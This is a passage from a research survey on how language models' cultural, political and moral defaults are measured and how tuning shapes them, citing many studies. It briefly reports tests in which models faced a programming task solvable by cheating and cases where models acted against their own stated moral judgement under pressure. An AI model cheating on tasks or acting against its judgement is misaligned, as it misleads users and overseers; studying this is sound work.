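where $x$ is the list of the model's ten answers, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the human answers, and $W_{\mathrm{rot}}$ holds the weights for the two axes. A fixed rescaling then turns $s$ into map coordinates, and the straight-line distance to a country measures the difference in values.

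Tao's team asked each question at temperature 0 and averaged the results over ten wordings of the prompt, such as "You are an average human being" and "You are a world citizen". GPT-4o's distance was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Eren and colleagues repeated the procedure with five openly released models, including Llama 4 and Gemma 3, and concluded that the earlier findings also apply to them.

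The map shows where a model's answers are centred but not how much they vary. Its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers. Because the model is prompted to give an average person's answer, the result partly measures how it portrays an average person.

The nearest country can also change with the questionnaire. Tao and colleagues found GPT-4 closest to Australia. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey based on Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Of the six countries they compared, the United States was closest to five of the models, including GPT-5, but Iran was closest to GPT-4. The two studies also used different temperatures and different sets of countries, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

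#### Free-form answers

Few people give chatbots multiple-choice surveys, so some researchers score ordinary text instead. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write out each person's reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each reply as for, against or neither. The researchers ranked the topics by the share in favour and correlated this ranking with the one from human surveys.

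A single response can now contain several views, but the task measures what a model expects other people to think, which may differ from the view it adopts when a user asks for advice. A rank correlation also cannot detect some kinds of narrowing. If tuning pushed every 60% share to 95% and every 40% share to 5%, the order of the topics and the score would stay the same.

### How reliable the answers are

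#### Option order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Every model favoured or avoided the option labelled "A", regardless of its content, and the bias was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that Phi-3-mini, a small tuned model, favoured later options. Reversing the order of the options moved its average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the direction of the bias differs between models, researchers usually average the answers over many orders.

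When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the base models' answers were close to an even split across the questions. The census answers vary much more, from nearly even for sex to almost all "no" for giving birth in the past year. A base model's 50/50 split may therefore reflect a failure to process the question rather than a divided public. In the example above, such a model would still score 0.99 with both countries.

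This also changes how to read comparisons between groups. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people with lower incomes and moderate views, and suggested that this might reflect the mix of people who write online. Dominguez-Olmedo's team offer the simpler explanation that models appear closest to whichever groups have the most evenly spread answers, and they also tested it on surveys from earlier studies. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a related problem. Models' answers for different countries bunched near the middle of almost every scale, so a country with middling values could look well represented by default.

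#### Wording and format

The broadest test of these problems is *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which studied five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only their presentation, either by reversing the answer scale or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than countries typically differ from one another (a standard deviation of 0.114 on the same 0-to-1 scale).

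In a second experiment, the researchers looked for values in the models' decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite poles of Hofstede's dimensions, then asked the models which version they preferred. Some preferences were much steadier than others. Asking for reasons before the rating had a measured effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.02 on attitudes to unequal power.

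Small changes in a question's wording can also change a model's answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 political statements with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. They tried ten versions of the opening question on two models. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the statements, and a Mistral model's did on 14. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

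A model's broad tendencies can still hold under prompt changes that make a precise ranking of countries unreliable. Both models stayed in the test's left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, and Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they shuffled the options and changed the prompt template.

#### Forced choice

Röttger and colleagues also gave ten tuned models the same options without requiring them to choose one. Five almost never chose. Among 100 of the replies that did not pick an option, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were refusals. The replies that argued both sides resemble Overton pluralism, and a forced choice would turn them into support for one side.

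Reading the probabilities of the option letters also forces a choice, though less visibly. Suppose a tuned model has a 97% chance of opening its reply with a disclaimer, a 2% chance of writing "A" and a 1% chance of writing "B". Rescaling the last two to add up to 100% gives a 67/33 split, which ignores the 97% chance of a disclaimer.

Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to argue that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found such a ranking when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The ranking therefore depends on making the model choose, which most users' questions don't do. This doesn't prove that the model would treat people equally, because a hidden preference could still affect a decision in which it must choose.

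### The language of the prompt

Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. Asking the questions in these languages did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people in the corresponding countries. When asked in Turkish about statements that call for violent protest, for example, the model defended the right to make them publicly, while 57% of respondents in Turkey said the government should be able to prevent them.

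Rystrøm and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and three Gemma models in four languages. They checked whether each model's answers were closer to US opinion than to opinion in the countries where people speak the language natively, and found that the result depended on the language.

| Prompt language | Models closer to US opinion |
|---|---|
| English | 6 of 6 |
| Dutch | 5 of 6 |
| Danish | 3 of 6 |
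| Portuguese | 0 of 6 |

Models with greater skill in a language did not reliably match local opinion more closely. Gemma models that scored higher on language tests matched local opinion better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this pattern was clear only for English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local opinion less well.

Noise limits all of these results. Repeated resamples of the human survey data correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models' answers were less consistent than that across repeated prompts, especially outside English. A model's consistency predicted its match with human opinion better than its language skill did, and the highest correlation with human opinion was only about 0.4. An apparent improvement in cultural alignment may therefore be partly due to reduced noise.

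Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that some models' values shifted with the language of the request. But language is a poor substitute for information about the user, since a question in Portuguese could come from Lisbon or São Paulo.

### Why countries are crude units

Averaging a country's answers hides disagreement within it, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge. A model can therefore score high against the national average while ignoring a minority. Suppose 80% of country A belongs to a group that splits 70/30 on a question and the other 20% belongs to a minority that splits 20/80, giving a national split of 60/40. A model that matches the larger group's 70/30 split has a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.99 with the country, but only 0.81 with the minority.

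Models match the views of some smaller groups less well than others. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models they tested were a poor match for the views of people aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Averages over topics can also mislead, since models that were liberal overall took conservative positions on religion.

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) divided Americans, Slovaks and Chinese people by sex, age and education. They had three models rate how important God was in the life of a person from each group, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% had themselves given a rating of 10. When given that description, the Polish model Bielik gave a rating of 5 about 90% of the time.

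Dividing a population into finer groups leaves fewer respondents in each. Czolgowski and Iyasele had to drop nine of their 72 groups because each contained fewer than ten respondents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% confidence interval for the distance between model and people was about 0.30 wide for the smallest remaining groups and under 0.05 for the largest. The survey wave they used also did not cover Poland, so they had to use Slovakia instead.

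Cultures also cross borders, and a model's country of origin does not reliably predict its views. Luther and Brown found that the views of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were further from China's than from those of any of the other five countries.

### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

A fair comparison asks every model and country the same questions and averages the results over different option orders and several wordings. Like a fair test of diversity, it also controls for the chat template. It reports the total probability each model gives to the valid options, so that readers can see when a score is based on only a small share of the model's probability.

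The base model needs a separate check. If it divides its answers evenly even on questions with an obvious or heavily one-sided answer, its even splits on contested questions are not evidence of balanced views. Random answers are a useful benchmark, because if the base model matches a country's responses no better than they do, the comparison gives no evidence that it reflects the country's opinions.

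Researchers also need to check whether tuning has only concentrated a model's answers or has also changed which answer it favours. They can do this by sharpening the base model's distribution, which shifts probability towards its most likely answers, until it is as concentrated as the tuned model's. If the base model splits 55/45 between two answers and the tuned model splits 95/5, sharpening accounts for the whole difference. If the base model instead splits 45/55, sharpening would push it towards the second answer, so tuning must have changed which answer is more likely. Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each human group's answers in the same way to see whether a very one-sided model matched the group's most common view.

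Studies should report a model's similarity with each country as well as the gap between those similarities. In the example of countries A and B, the gap in favour of A grew by 0.14 while similarity with A fell by 0.13. Reporting only the gap would make the model appear to have moved towards A. Ryan and colleagues' main comparison uses only the gap, tracking how much closer a model is to the United States than to each of the other countries.

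Researchers can sample free-form answers at the temperature setting that users get to see whether a difference in the probabilities of answer options carries over into ordinary replies. These choices give researchers many chances to find a striking result, so Khan and colleagues recommend registering the methods before running the test.

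## How tuning changes cultural and moral defaults

A chatbot's default views may match those of one population because of its pretraining data, SFT or preference tuning. Researchers ask the model the same questions after each training stage to separate these influences.

### A study of nine related models

Ryan and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind, using two base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven models that developers had built from them.

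| Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Not released | Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | People |
| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | GPT-4 |
| Mistral | Mistral SFT | Zephyr (DPO) | GPT-4 |
| Mistral | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling (RLHF) | GPT-4 |

Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, and its SFT version is missing, so the study can't show how much of that model's change came from SFT and how much from RLHF.

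#### Agreement with national surveys

The researchers compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The table shows how much more similar each model's answers were to those from the United States than to those from another country, in percentage points. A negative number means the model's answers were closer to those from the other country.

| Compared with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
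|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other families showed similar trends. Both base models were closer to Nigeria than to the United States, while every tuned model was closer to the United States. Tuning did not clearly change how close the models were to the United States relative to Germany, Australia and Brazil. "Americanisation" is therefore too narrow a name for the effect, because tuning favoured a group of countries that includes the United States.

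These are small shifts in a relative measure, so they do not show that any tuned model became more similar to the United States. The base models may be close to Nigeria only because they tend to split their answers evenly.

#### English dialects and other languages

Ryan's team also tested how well the models understood speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. They used transcripts of a recorded game in which one player gave hints about a secret word and the other tried to guess it. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked the model for the word.

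Before tuning, Llama 2 guessed about 5% of the words correctly and Mistral about 8%, with little difference between dialects. SFT raised Mistral's accuracy for all three dialects, but by different amounts. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| SFT model | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

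Across the models, SFT widened the gap between dialects from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning changed much less, though it significantly raised Zephyr's accuracy for American English. Every group of speakers ended up with a more useful model, and Americans gained the most. Part of the imbalance may have existed before SFT, because a model that gets 5% of the answers right has little room to do worse on one dialect than another.

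The results for other languages were better than the developers' focus on English would suggest. On a multiple-choice reading test in nine languages, tuning improved most scores and did not significantly lower any. On a harder test, where the model had to extract an answer from a paragraph, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

The SFT data probably explain the difference. Tülu's developers meant to train an English assistant, but 13.1% of their examples were in other languages, mostly from conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Zephyr's SFT data were 99.9% English. All four finished models got worse at extracting answers in Bengali. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's contained none.

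#### A reward model whose preferences did not carry over

The reward model used to train Starling is public, so Ryan and colleagues could examine its preferences directly. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They answered each question with each of 181 countries and ranked the countries by the reward their answers received. For questions about something bad, such as which country people never want to visit, they reversed the ranking.

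Gallup had polled Americans on how favourably they viewed some of the same countries. The reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll, where 1 would mean an identical order. Britain, Canada, Japan and France ranked highest among the shared countries, and North Korea ranked last.

The team also ranked the countries by how predictable the same answers were to each language model. Starling's ranking was close to those of Mistral and the other models built on Mistral, and had little in common with the reward model's.

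RLHF can explain this because it rewards only the answers that a model writes during training. If the training prompts never lead the model to compare countries, the reward model's preferences among countries are never applied, however strong they are. The formula for the optimal model sets a separate target for each training prompt, and the model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises. An audit of a reward model therefore shows which preferences training could amplify. The developer's choice of prompts partly determines which of these preferences are amplified.

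The two rankings use different measures, though. A sentence's predictability depends partly on how often the country's name appears in text, so a tuned model's ranking would stay close to its base model's even if tuning had changed the opinions it expresses. Asking Starling the questions and reading its replies would have been a more direct test.

### Political views and social groups

Santurkar and colleagues compared base and tuned models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with groups of Americans. The table gives similarity scores for three of the OpenAI models, where 1 is a perfect match.

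| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The base model matched moderates and poorer people best, while both tuned models matched liberals and richer people best. The tuned models also leaned towards people with more education. Every similarity score in the table is lower for the tuned models than for the base model, including the score for liberals. They look more liberal because their similarity to conservatives fell further than their similarity to liberals.

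This reversal did not require RLHF, since OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 without it. But tuning may not account for all of the difference, because the tuned models came from a different base model than davinci. AI21's tuned model differed much less from its base models and, like them, matched moderates and people with low incomes best.

OpenAI's tuned models matched groups that resemble the young, educated contractors Ouyang and colleagues described. Santurkar's team does not conclude that the contractors caused the match, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

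Much of text-davinci-003's lower similarity to human answers arose because it gave one option a probability above 99% on most questions, whereas people in every political group disagree among themselves. For example, it gave approval of Joe Biden more than 99%. The researchers therefore also compared the model with each group's most common answers, and it closely matched those of liberals and moderates. They describe the result as close to a caricature of those groups. They didn't run the same comparison using the most likely answers of the base model, davinci, so the test doesn't show whether those already leaned the same way.

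Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Rozado, who found that most chatbots lean left on standard political tests while their base models are fairly neutral. They take this as a sign that political preferences form during fine-tuning. But random answers would also score near the centre, so the tests may have missed a leaning in the base models.

### What the training text contributes

Researchers can also look for a political leaning in the training text itself. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about 1.4 million documents from the training data of three open model families. They excluded code and mathematics datasets, then had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

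| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main base-model text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Falcon 2, base-model text | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, base-model text | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contained less political material, but it was more one-sided. In a test on news articles, the labelling models detected 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher. For DPO, what the model learned depends on which answer in each pair was preferred, so document counts are weak evidence of this.

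The team then gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting guides, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They sampled 30 answers to each of 72 versions of every statement. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the training data at 0.88. Most base models already showed this link, and it persisted through post-training.

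This is good evidence that tuning does not create a model's political leanings from nothing, but it does not prove that the documents caused the stances. Eight issues is a small sample, and some policies, such as protecting the environment, may be popular both in web text and among the people who write and rate answers.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) looked for a similar link in an earlier OLMo model, using the model's views on 32 US Supreme Court cases. Those views did not correlate significantly with the stances in the SFT or preference data. But the SFT data contained relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the preference data for only 10, so the test could easily have missed a real link.

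#### Moral concepts in base models

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for these concerns in the internal activity of seven base models and their tuned versions. All five were already distinguishable in the base models. Tuning strengthened some patterns and weakened others, and the changes differed between model families.

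The study measured whether a model can distinguish moral concerns such as loyalty and fairness, not how it weighs them. A model may represent loyalty clearly and still rank it below fairness in every decision. Still, the result makes it unlikely that post-training has to teach models moral concepts. Post-training mostly changes how models use the concepts they already have.

#### Answers that arrive with SFT

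*The One-Word Census* (2026) found that simpler defaults also come partly from the base model and partly from tuning. It asked 105 models for one-word answers and, for a few open families, compared the answers at different stages of training. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the answer most common across all the models 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after SFT and changed little after DPO and reinforcement learning. The base model already ranked the common answers highly, and SFT made it give them more often. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions.

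One default seemed to come from the tuning data. When asked to pick a word, the base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, although only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contained the word. DPO cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. A default can therefore emerge in one stage of tuning and largely disappear by the end, so a study of only the finished model would miss it.

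### Whether SFT or preference tuning sets political stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Value Drifts*. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and measured the models' stances repeatedly during training. They used 550 prompts from PRISM on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Each model wrote five free-form answers to every prompt, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

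#### The effect of the SFT data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points.

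Both shifts followed the content of the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, without any particular political stance in mind. The models trained on WildChat probably inherited their neutrality from GPT-3.5.

#### The effect of ordinary preference data

The researchers next trained their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used RLHF, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They conclude that preference tuning caused little or no change in the models' values, but their figures for UltraFeedback suggest a larger change. The table shows the change in the share of neutral answers, in percentage points.

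| Topic | RLHF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

All nine numbers are negative, so every method made the model more likely to take a side on these topics. RLHF and SimPO turned almost all of the lost neutrality into support, while DPO turned most of it into opposition on immigration and climate change. Several of these shifts are as large as the 15-point rise in support that the researchers attribute to SFT on Alpaca. SFT caused the largest change, but "little or no change" understates the effect of preference tuning.

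At least with this dataset, the shifts count against the suggestion that ordinary preference tuning encourages models to present several perspectives.

#### The effect of a clear difference in values

Bhatia and colleagues give a convincing reason why preference tuning did not have a larger effect. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took about the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Optimisation can greatly enlarge a preference that is in the data, but most of these pairs showed little preference for one stance over another.

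They tested this by writing new pairs for 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was. The results for immigration in the smaller Llama model depended strongly on the method:

- DPO raised support by 53 points when the data preferred support. When they preferred opposition, the model moved only part of the way.
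- SimPO raised support by 15 points.
- RLHF changed support by 0 points in one version and 2 in the other.

The team attributes the RLHF result to the KL penalty, and a smaller β did produce larger shifts. However, an RLHF run that learned little for some other reason would give the same result. For DPO, the team reports that a smaller β produced smaller shifts, the opposite of what the formula for the optimum predicts. One possible reason is that the gradient from each preference pair scales with β, so a short run with a small β may end well before it reaches the optimum, which is also farther from the starting model.

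#### Evidence from Gemini

Companies rarely publish their intermediate models, but an informal report from Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The tests included alignment dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, and a programming task that could be solved by cheating. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly.

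The team had not expected this, and warns that it may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini. The tests covered safety, not political or cultural views, but they show that SFT can set important defaults in models far larger than those Bhatia's team trained.

### Moral dilemmas at different stages

Preference tuning plays a larger role in comparisons on moral questions. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared the SFT and DPO versions of four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, DPO generally shifted reasoning from outcomes (consequentialist) towards rules and duties (deontological). But DPO also made all four models more inclined to save the larger group of people, a choice usually associated with consequentialist reasoning. Tuning can evidently shift a model's justifications and its decisions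 in different directions.

*RoleConflictBench* (2025) gives models situations in which two social roles conflict, such as parent and employee, and records which value each choice reflects. The table shows how often OLMo 2 prioritised two of these values.

| Area of life and value | Base | After SFT | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family: benevolence (care for people close to you) | 37% | 64% | 83% |
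| Occupation: security | 55% | 82% | 78% |

SFT made the larger change in both rows, but the later stages added another 19 points to benevolence. The base model had put more weight on conformity and universalism (concern for all people) than the tuned models did, so tuning concentrated the model's choices on fewer values. No model at any stage prioritised power, pleasure or excitement, so tuning did not cause those absences.

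A model's stated judgement may also differ from what it does. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave models 248 scenarios in which some pressure favoured the wrong action. Each model chose an action as the agent in the scenario and, in a separate conversation, judged which action was right. OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes acted against their own judgement. Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B showed no detectable gap between judgement and action.

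Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct share Llama 3.1 as their base model, so this difference must come from post-training. A survey of values would not detect the difference, because it records only the judgement.

### Where current models stand

Most studies of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 test only the finished models, so they describe the defaults that users encounter but cannot isolate the effect of tuning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which tested models from five American and Chinese developers, acknowledges this limitation in its own results. The models had quite different post-training, which might explain why their moral judgements differed, but they also differed in other ways.

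#### Politics and morality

*PoliticsBench* (2026) placed eight models in role-play conversations and scored their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of them averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average could not be distinguished from zero. The test used only 20 scenarios, so it is better at showing the models' general leaning than at ranking them.

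Models show a similar lean on moral tests. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families most often chose actions based on care and fairness, and rarely those based on loyalty or sanctity. This pattern roughly matches the moral outlook that psychologists find in rich Western countries. However, the result depended on the question format. GPT-4o rarely chose sanctity from a list of options but agreed with it fairly often when it was the only option.

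A Western outlook can differ from that of the average American. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of US adults and found that most models gave more weight than the sample did to the foundations that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. Larger and more capable models differed more from the public than smaller ones did. The study used few questions and few answers per model, and its author calls the findings preliminary.

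The Moral Machine project has collected 40 million human decisions on dilemmas about unavoidable car crashes, from 233 countries and territories, which makes differences between countries easier to see. People in different places disagree about how far to favour the young over the old, or the many over the few. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 19 language models on these dilemmas, in which most models agreed only weakly with the preferences of individual countries.

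#### Models built outside the United States

A model's cultural defaults can differ from those of its developer's country. In the Hofstede survey by Luther and Brown, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 was far from China and closer to the United States than any of the other seven models, with a total difference of 52 points across the six dimensions. GPT-5 was next, at 87. Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, was closest to Iran, and the French model Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries.

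*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also found that American values persist in Chinese models. It cites a contrary result from 2024, in which the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist values while GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist ones. The studies used different models and tests, so it is unclear whether Chinese models have changed or the earlier result was specific to ChatGLM-2 and Ernie.

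In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele reported that none of their three models, built in the United States, Poland and China, best matched its home country. They used Slovakia in place of Poland. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese people worse than any other model matched any country. The researchers asked the models to answer as people with particular backgrounds, so this result reflects how the models portray others as well as their defaults.

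None of these studies can show why Chinese models would have American defaults. English text in the base model's training data, SFT on answers from American chatbots, and preferences supplied by American models could all have this effect.

#### Defaults that change with the language

A finished model may have different defaults in different languages. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right and translated them into seven other languages. A language model then rated the models' replies from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Most models were more accepting of restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 varied the most, from 2.8 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi.

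In every language tested together, the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. The researchers also compared the models with four people on 20 of the scenarios. None of the models differed significantly from the people when answering on a numerical scale, but nine of eleven did in free-form replies, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more often than the people did. Four people are too few to represent any public, but the difference between response formats is another reason to be careful with defaults measured only by multiple choice.

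### Intended defaults

Some differences between a model and the public are deliberate, because a model that matched the public exactly would also repeat its prejudices. For this reason, Santurkar and colleagues say their similarity scores should not become a target, and give racist views as an example of opinions a model should not match.

Other defaults may be side effects of an intended one. The study that compared models with US adults suggests that models may give loyalty low weight because dilemmas about loyalty often set it against honesty, and developers train their models to be honest. A model that refuses to lie for a friend will seem to undervalue loyalty, even if nobody intended this. This explanation is untested, but it shows why a lean towards "liberal" foundations need not come from raters' political views.

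Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model's default was chosen deliberately or arose by accident. Probably nobody decided that Starling's reward model should rank countries as Americans do, whereas a refusal to insult a religion probably reflects a written policy. Ryan and colleagues recommend that developers publish their decisions about every stage of tuning, including who gave the feedback and which kinds of request they had in mind.

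An intended default may also be less deeply established than a model's behavior suggests. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested a small model, OLMo 2 1B, at several stages of post-training with CrowS-Pairs. This test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two paired sentences, so 50% would mean no overall preference. The model scored 59.1% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Its score for disability rose from 69% to 72% with DPO and ended at 71%.

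The test measures which sentences a model assigns high probability, and a model can refuse to write a stereotype while still assigning it high probability. The tuning may therefore work well in ordinary conversation despite these scores. The scores suggest that, at least in this small model, the later stages of tuning left the underlying associations almost unchanged.

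## What prompting can recover

A tuned model can keep associations that rarely appear in its output. Similarly, when an answer disappears from the output, tuning may have erased it or only made it unlikely by default. Changing the prompt or the sampling settings helps to distinguish these cases because it doesn't alter the trained model. If a new prompt brings the answer back, tuning did not erase it, but if no prompt does, the answer may be gone or the right prompt may not have been found.

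### Raising the temperature

Temperature acts on one token at a time, as the formula in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) shows. It applies equally at every position, although some tokens determine the answer's argument and others affect only its wording.

Suppose a tuned model assigns 99% probability to the token that begins an argument for a higher minimum wage and 1% to the one that begins an argument for job training. A temperature of 2 raises job training to 9%. Later in the same answer, the model assigns 99% to the only word that fits and divides the remaining 1% evenly among 1,000 words that don't. The same temperature cuts the fitting word to 24%, because all 1,000 small probabilities grow. The text therefore becomes incoherent long before the two policies are balanced. Top-p sampling reduces this problem by excluding unlikely tokens, but it may exclude the 1% view as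 well.

Experiments show that temperature also has a weak effect on the variety of ideas. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked for new fitness product ideas and sorted them by meaning. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and the number of category combinations from 89 to 97. At 2.0 the output was often garbled. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that, in simulations of interacting models, variety of meaning within a run was generally greatest at intermediate temperatures and lower at 0 and 2.

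One wrong token can spoil the answer to a mathematics problem. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model adding up the price of football gear. For the cost of the cleats, the model's most likely next number was 20, which led to the correct total of 115, whereas choosing 30 led to 105. The researchers trained a small classifier to detect such risky positions from the model's internal activity. The method takes the most likely token at those positions and samples elsewhere. On three sets of mathematics problems, this gave a better balance of accuracy and diversity than an ordinary high temperature. The classifier learned from problems with checkable answers, so the method does not carry over directly to stories or opinions.

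Some changes to how a model reasons make its answers more varied without as much sampling noise. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 produced answers about as diverse as reasoning in English at 2.0.

### Verbalized sampling

In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers at once, such as five short stories about a bear, and for the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method in response to typicality bias, argue that a tuned model still tends towards one response to each prompt, but that this response depends on what the user requests. In their account, the most likely response to a request for one joke is a stereotypical joke, while the most likely response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a set that reflects the range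 of jokes in the base model's training text.

This explanation was tested by asking a model to name a US state. Ordinary prompts repeatedly returned California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead listed all the states with probabilities, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text (KL divergence of 0.12).

The main experiments covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each. The researchers collected 30 answers per prompt, five at a time, and measured diversity by embedding distance. Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts. When asked in the ordinary way for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," a model repeatedly wrote about a woman named Elara who vanishes from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star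 going out and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

People also noticed the difference. In the table, raters scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per request | A list of answers | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
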